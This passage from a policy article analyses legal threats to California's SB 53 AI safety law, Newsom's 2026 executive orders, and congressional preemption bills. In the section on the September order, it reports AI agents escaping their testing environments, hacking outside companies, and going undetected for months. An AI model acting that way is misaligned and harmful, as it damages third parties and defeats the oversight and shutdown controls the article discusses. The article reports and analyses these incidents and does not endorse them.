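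The state replaced its law before a judge had ruled on the merits. Jung counts the episode as the Task Force's first win. The administration got what it wanted, but not a decision it could cite against another state.

Colorado's leaders were also unusually willing to lose their law. Weiser and the governor, Jared Polis, had both expressed reservations about it, and legislators had already postponed it. Bullock noted in December that Polis, a Democrat, was willing to support broad federal preemption to get rid of the law, and predicted that a federal attack might meet little resistance there. California's leaders have shown no such reservations about SB 53.

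Colorado's replacement law did not satisfy the FTC, which still used the state's law as the example in its July proposal. According to Inside Privacy, the commission objected that companies could be held liable for discriminatory results when their customers used the AI.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI had sued California first, in December 2025. Its target was AB 2013, a 2024 law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. The company argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak, and was too vague.

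xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, and the trial court refused. To get one, a company generally has to show that it will probably win and that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. A refusal is therefore a setback for xAI but not a final ruling that AB 2013 is constitutional. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The appeal was still pending on April 29, 2026, according to Cooper and colleagues.

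The federal government had not joined this case as a party by late April, since its first such intervention was in Colorado. xAI also did not need the order to sue, because a company can challenge a state law that binds it regardless of the president's policy. The suit is part of the same campaign against state AI laws, but there is no evidence that the order caused it.

The AB 2013 case still matters more for SB 53 than the Colorado case does, because AB 2013, like SB 53, makes AI companies publish information they might prefer to keep private. Colorado's law mainly concerned discrimination. If the Ninth Circuit decides when California may require such disclosures, its decision will bind every federal trial court in the state.

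### Does existing federal law preempt SB 53?

After the White House removed its criticism of SB 53 from the draft order, Bullock thought it "merely probable", no longer "virtually certain", that the administration would target the law. If it did, it could first argue that federal law already displaces SB 53.

The best version of this argument relies on the FCC. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, had said the agency was "taking a look" at whether the Communications Act gives it power over AI. If the Act does, the FCC could adopt one national disclosure standard that displaces SB 53's requirements, and developers would not have to report the same risks differently to different states.

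But that act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The Supreme Court has also made such claims harder to win. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a question of great economic or political importance. President Biden's Commerce Department had tried to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from frontier developers, but Bullock knew of no comparable power for the FCC. The FCC also cannot preempt state laws with a standard it has not adopted.

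The FTC's theory fits SB 53 even less well, because SB 53 does not require developers to change what their models produce. It penalizes large developers for materially misleading statements, which is consistent with the federal ban on deception. It also allows developers to follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, which makes a conflict even less likely.

Bullock observed that any business burdened by a preempted state law could challenge it without the Justice Department's help, and he knew of no such challenge to the best-known AI laws. Four months later, xAI sued Colorado on four claims, none based on preemption.

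### The Commerce Clause argument

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for using the dormant Commerce Clause in September 2025. The law firm Paul Hastings predicted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Challenging State AI Laws* that the clause would be the Task Force's main legal theory.

The strongest version of the argument is that a developer trains one model to offer worldwide and cannot cheaply train another for California. California's requirements may therefore shape the product that people use in Texas, and other states can add their own. According to a16z, bills such as New York's RAISE Act, which closely resembles SB 53, are unlikely to make residents much safer. If so, a law that imposes even a moderate burden could fail the *Pike* test, which weighs burdens against local benefits.

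The Supreme Court's 2023 pork decision, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, makes this hard to win, since California's rule survived even though it heavily affected farms in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such policy choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives." But four justices would have let the producers continue with their claim that the rule burdened interstate commerce too much, and a challenger to SB 53 would try to build on their view.

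Even *Pike* helps a16z less than it might seem. Arizona wanted cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there too, to protect its growers' reputation. The Court noted that this was not a safety law, a kind of local regulation it had long accepted. SB 53 is a safety law, and to strike it down a judge would have to conclude that its benefits were too small to justify its burden on interstate commerce. Bullock thinks a federal court is unlikely to overrule a legislature on that question.

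SB 53 also treats developers in California the same as those elsewhere. Many leading AI companies are based there, so much of the cost falls on the state's own industry, which is the opposite of protectionism. The law mostly requires documents, so a developer can publish one safety framework for the whole world without training a separate model for California. The burden would be heavier if many states required different frameworks, but that is a better argument for an act of Congress than for striking down this law.

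Neither side is neutral. a16z invests in AI companies, and KQED listed it among the firms that had spent tens of millions of dollars to block or weaken action in Congress. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, welcomed the order because it "creates space for builders". Bullock clearly thinks well of SB 53, which he calls "light-touch". But his argument on this theory is stronger, because *Ross* is recent and the facts in that case were worse for California.

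### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is the greatest danger to SB 53. It limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it also protects companies. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been lenient when a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, but much stricter when a state makes a business express an opinion.

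A challenger would say that a safety framework is unlike a list of ingredients. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, yet SB 53 makes large developers publicly explain how they assess and address that risk. Two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions support this objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court sided with Musk's social media company against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories like hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful content. In both cases, the court thought California was probably forcing companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

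California would answer that those laws were about lawful speech by users, which the state could not regulate directly, while SB 53 is about physical and financial harm from a product, such as one that helps someone make a biological weapon. Developers write their own frameworks, and the state doesn't tell them what to conclude. SB 53 also lets them redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security if published, which would help California against a claim like xAI's that the state was taking its secrets.

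Both arguments are serious, and a court might well uphold some parts of the law and strike down others. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services about past incidents look much like the accident reports that other industries file. The published frameworks and risk assessments call for more judgment, so they are easier to challenge. Large developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily, which suggests that the burden is light, but they could still object to the state requiring it.

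An AI company would be a more natural plaintiff than the Justice Department, because the speech at issue belongs to the company. xAI is an obvious candidate because it trains frontier models, has a commercial interest in keeping its methods private, and has already made compelled-speech claims against both California and Colorado. Jung pointed out in his WLF commentary that the department relied on xAI to bring the Colorado case and would face greater difficulties in suits it started alone.

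## What did Newsom and Congress do in the year after the order?

During 2026 Newsom signed executive orders on state purchasing, displaced workers and frontier AI safety. By November his administration was recommending rules much stricter than SB 53. Meanwhile, the White House and members of Congress worked on legislation that could override SB 53.

### Using the state's purchasing power

On March 30, 2026, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* on how the state buys and uses AI. Like a president, a governor can use such an order to direct his own agencies, but not to create general duties for private companies. Newsom gave two state departments until July 28 to propose new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Bidders would explain their safeguards against harmful bias, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and civil liberties violations such as unlawful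 surveillance. He also asked for reforms to keep the state from hiring companies that a court had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

Another clause requires California's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer thinks the designation is improper, the state will tell its departments how to keep buying from that company. Newsom's office said in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* that he was responding to federal "contracting missteps" and to attempts to make companies violate their users' rights. The office did not name the companies.

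Trump's order proposed to leave some fields to the states, including their own purchase and use of AI. Courts also generally give a state more freedom under the dormant Commerce Clause when it acts as a buyer. California can therefore ask its suppliers about bias, the subject that got Colorado's law into trouble, with less legal risk than if it regulated every company. But a company that doesn't want state contracts can ignore the questions.

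Much of Newsom's order promotes AI. He told agencies to give state employees access to vetted AI tools and to build a trial website that helps people find services after events such as losing a home or starting a business. In the announcement, he reused the funding figures and the list of laws from his December release and again complained that Republicans in Washington could not pass basic protections, but he did not repeat the corruption charge.

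That week, Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) predicted that AI companies would probably treat California's rules as a de facto national standard, because they would adapt to the rules to keep doing business there while Congress stalled. Trump had complained about states having this kind of influence beyond their borders.

In May, Newsom ordered state agencies to plan help for workers displaced by AI, including retraining and a public dashboard of AI-related layoffs (Russell, *Gavin Newsom orders California to plan for aid to workers*, 2026). He signed new worker protections on September 30, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

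### The September order and the "kill switch"

Newsom's next order on frontier AI followed a summer of safety incidents. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, for the news site CalMatters, that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their testing environments and attacked outside websites and companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea. Trump called the demands a "conspiracy".

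On September 18 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Part of it speeds up two laws he had signed earlier that month. By May 1, 2027, the Government Operations Agency must publish the application criteria for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess AI models for safety under SB 813. The agency must also set up a registry of AI auditors under AB 1405 by December 1, 2027.

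The rest of the order asks how California should change its existing AI safety laws. Newsom gave the agency until November 16, about two months, to consult national experts and the Office of Emergency Services and report on whether four changes were technically feasible and likely to work:

- Large frontier developers would have verification organizations on site, carrying out periodic audits and evaluations.
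- An independent body would verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to produce.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", an emergency means of shutting a model down, and a verification organization would keep checking that it worked.
- Companies would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model, including the kinds that had recently come to light.

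By asking for a new definition in the last item, Newsom effectively admitted that SB 53 might not have required reports of the summer's break-ins. The second item addresses another weakness in the law, that large developers assess their own risks and the state has no independent check on what they publish.

The order does not specify how a kill switch would work. A company can cut off access to a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that users have downloaded or that a thief or the model itself has moved elsewhere. A legal requirement would therefore have to specify which copies the switch must reach and how quickly. The switch would also need to be checked more than once, since a developer may later connect the model to new tools or run it in new places.

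On September 23, less than eight weeks before the deadline, Newsom named four experts to advise the agency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Jason Goldman had been the first White House chief digital officer, and Alondra Nelson had led the White House science office. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University works on AI alignment and regulation, and Rob Reich of Stanford had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

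### Had Newsom reversed his veto?

Kuang pointed out that Newsom was reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed in 2024, and called this a "change of tune". She is right about the kill switch, since SB 1047 contained a similar requirement.

Newsom gave his reasons in the order's preamble. He cited revelations that people had apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons, and that AI agents had defeated security measures and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. He added that many Americans and some company leaders were now asking for stricter regulation.

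These events are a good reason to act in 2026 but a weaker defense of the veto, because SB 1047 was meant to prepare for such dangers before they appeared. Newsom objected in his veto that the bill covered only the largest models, yet two years later the order's proposal for on-site auditors also covered only large frontier developers. He had evidently come to think that a law aimed at the biggest companies was worth having, and had already acted on that view by signing SB 53.

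### What the experts delivered

The state released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Its recommendations, which Newsom's office summarized in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go well beyond SB 53.

| Subject | SB 53 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes and follows its own framework | The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies |
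| Outside checks | Large developers explain how they use outside evaluators | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Emergency shutdown | No requirement | Companies have verified shutdown protocols, and the state can order an immediate shutdown |
| Incidents | Developers report "critical safety incidents" | Companies report more kinds of incident |
| AI that develops AI | Large developers summarize risks from internal use | The state can cap recursive self-improvement |

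In recursive self-improvement, an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The fear is that each model could help build a stronger one faster than people can check the results. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had analyzed Trump's order, praised the report and said it included a ban on this practice, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

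The report would give the state standby authority to cap automated AI research once it created a material risk of catastrophe, which is less than a ban. AI Special Session, which wants lawmakers to impose a cap now, quotes the report on its campaign page *Newsom*: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners argue that the danger may become clear only when it is too late to act. There is a case for waiting, since a cap would also restrict useful research, but waiting works only if the state can spot the danger in time. That depends on the testing and incident reports in the other recommendations.

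The proposal for baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, which partly addresses Newsom's 2024 objection. That includes small firms, whose compliance costs Trump had cited as a reason for his order.

Most of the other praise in Newsroom America's article came from safety advocates, and the article is based on material from Newsom's own office, so it doesn't show what the industry thought. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers.

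If California enacted these recommendations, they would be harder to defend against a Commerce Clause challenge than SB 53, which mostly requires documents. An order to shut down a model could cut off its users in every state, and a cap on automated research could delay products that people in Texas would buy. California could point to a much larger safety benefit, especially after the summer's incidents, but a judge would have to weigh it against a much larger burden on interstate commerce. Trump's complaint about "approvals" would also be stronger if a developer needed outside verification at each stage.

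### The suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI two days before the report came out, using existing powers without waiting for Congress or new state laws.

The state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public, which is broader than anything SB 53 penalizes. The law's penalties would also be small for a company of OpenAI's size. SB 53 has no general rule that a developer must prevent harm, and the November recommendations would bring California closer to one.

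### The handover to Becerra

Newsom had few weeks to enact his detailed plan before leaving office in January 2027. His successor is Xavier Becerra, a Democrat who previously served as state attorney general and as President Biden's health secretary.

Newsom had been considering calling a special session since September. On November 23 he told the Sacramento Press Club, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," meaning the Legislature's leaders, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). The leaders had made no public commitment.

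On December 1, Newsom announced a smaller step, an executive order that he planned to sign the following week. It would let agencies "fast-track their administrative work" for AI laws that he expected to pass within months, Wolffe (2026) reported for CalMatters in *With Becerra in the wings*. He had not signed it as of December 5. Such an order could have agencies prepare forms, staff and procedures, but it could not give the state a shutdown power that legislators had not yet approved, and Becerra could revoke it.

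Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report but did not name them. Wolffe noted two relevant proposals. Josh Becker, who co-wrote California's chatbot law, has a bill on the "pacing" of AI development, and Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. A special session would let such laws take effect immediately, but the new Legislature was not due to be sworn in until December 7. Newsom thought Becerra was more likely to call the session, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (2026).

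Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he would move quickly to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety," he said in the statement, which Newsroom America quoted. He did not mention the cap on recursive self-improvement, the most far-reaching recommendation. That may only be because press statements are short, but he has committed himself least to this recommendation. His spokesman did not immediately answer Wolffe's questions.

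Asked whether the planned order was an attempt to influence the next administration, Newsom bristled and said he was doing his job. The order could do both, because the next governor would have less reason to delay a law if an agency had already begun preparing for it.

### Preemption returns to Congress

An act of Congress could still override all of this. In March 2026 the White House released its legislative recommendations for a national AI framework, which Trump had assigned to two advisers in Section 8 of his order. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the recommendations and the order as part of a strategy to remove regulation that the administration considers burdensome. States kept passing AI laws anyway. The recommendations alone had no effect on SB 53, since only Congress could turn them into law.

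In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a House bill that would bar state laws about model development for three years. SB 53 would be an obvious target because companies take on its main duties by training frontier models. California might be able to save some parts, such as its whistleblower protections, by arguing that they regulate employment. Laws about how companies offer AI to the public, such as its companion chatbot law, would also be easier to defend.

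The bar would weaken the November recommendations even more, because requiring tests during a model's training and capping the use of AI to build new models both plainly regulate development. It would last three years, much less than the ten Republicans proposed in 2025, but long enough to cover most of Becerra's first term.

Trahan's revisions of November 19 would make the federal rules a floor. For example, if Congress gave developers 30 days to report a serious incident, California could keep its 15-day deadline, and a company that met California's deadline would satisfy both laws. If Congress instead barred state rules on the subject, the company could take the full 30 days. A floor would therefore leave SB 53 in force wherever it was at least as strict as federal law, and California could also add the November recommendations.

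This is very close to what Newsom had requested the day before, when he asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or use it "as a floor, not a ceiling," according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Cirrone's Fox Business article, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (2026), reports that he had also called for stricter federal regulation when he signed the September order. His position had changed little since he signed SB 53, when he offered to align California's rules with federal standards that were at least as protective. But the California framework he now wanted the federal government to match included outside testing and a shutdown power, so a federal copy of SB 53 might no longer satisfy him.

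Supporters of preemption would lose most of what they want under a federal minimum standard, because companies would still have to check whether California, New York or another state required more. The argument for accepting one is that it would put federal duties in place at once, including in states that have passed no AI laws.

The Congress elected in the November midterms takes office on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires, including the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July. Supporters of either approach to state law would then have to reintroduce their bills, at about the time Becerra takes over as governor of California.
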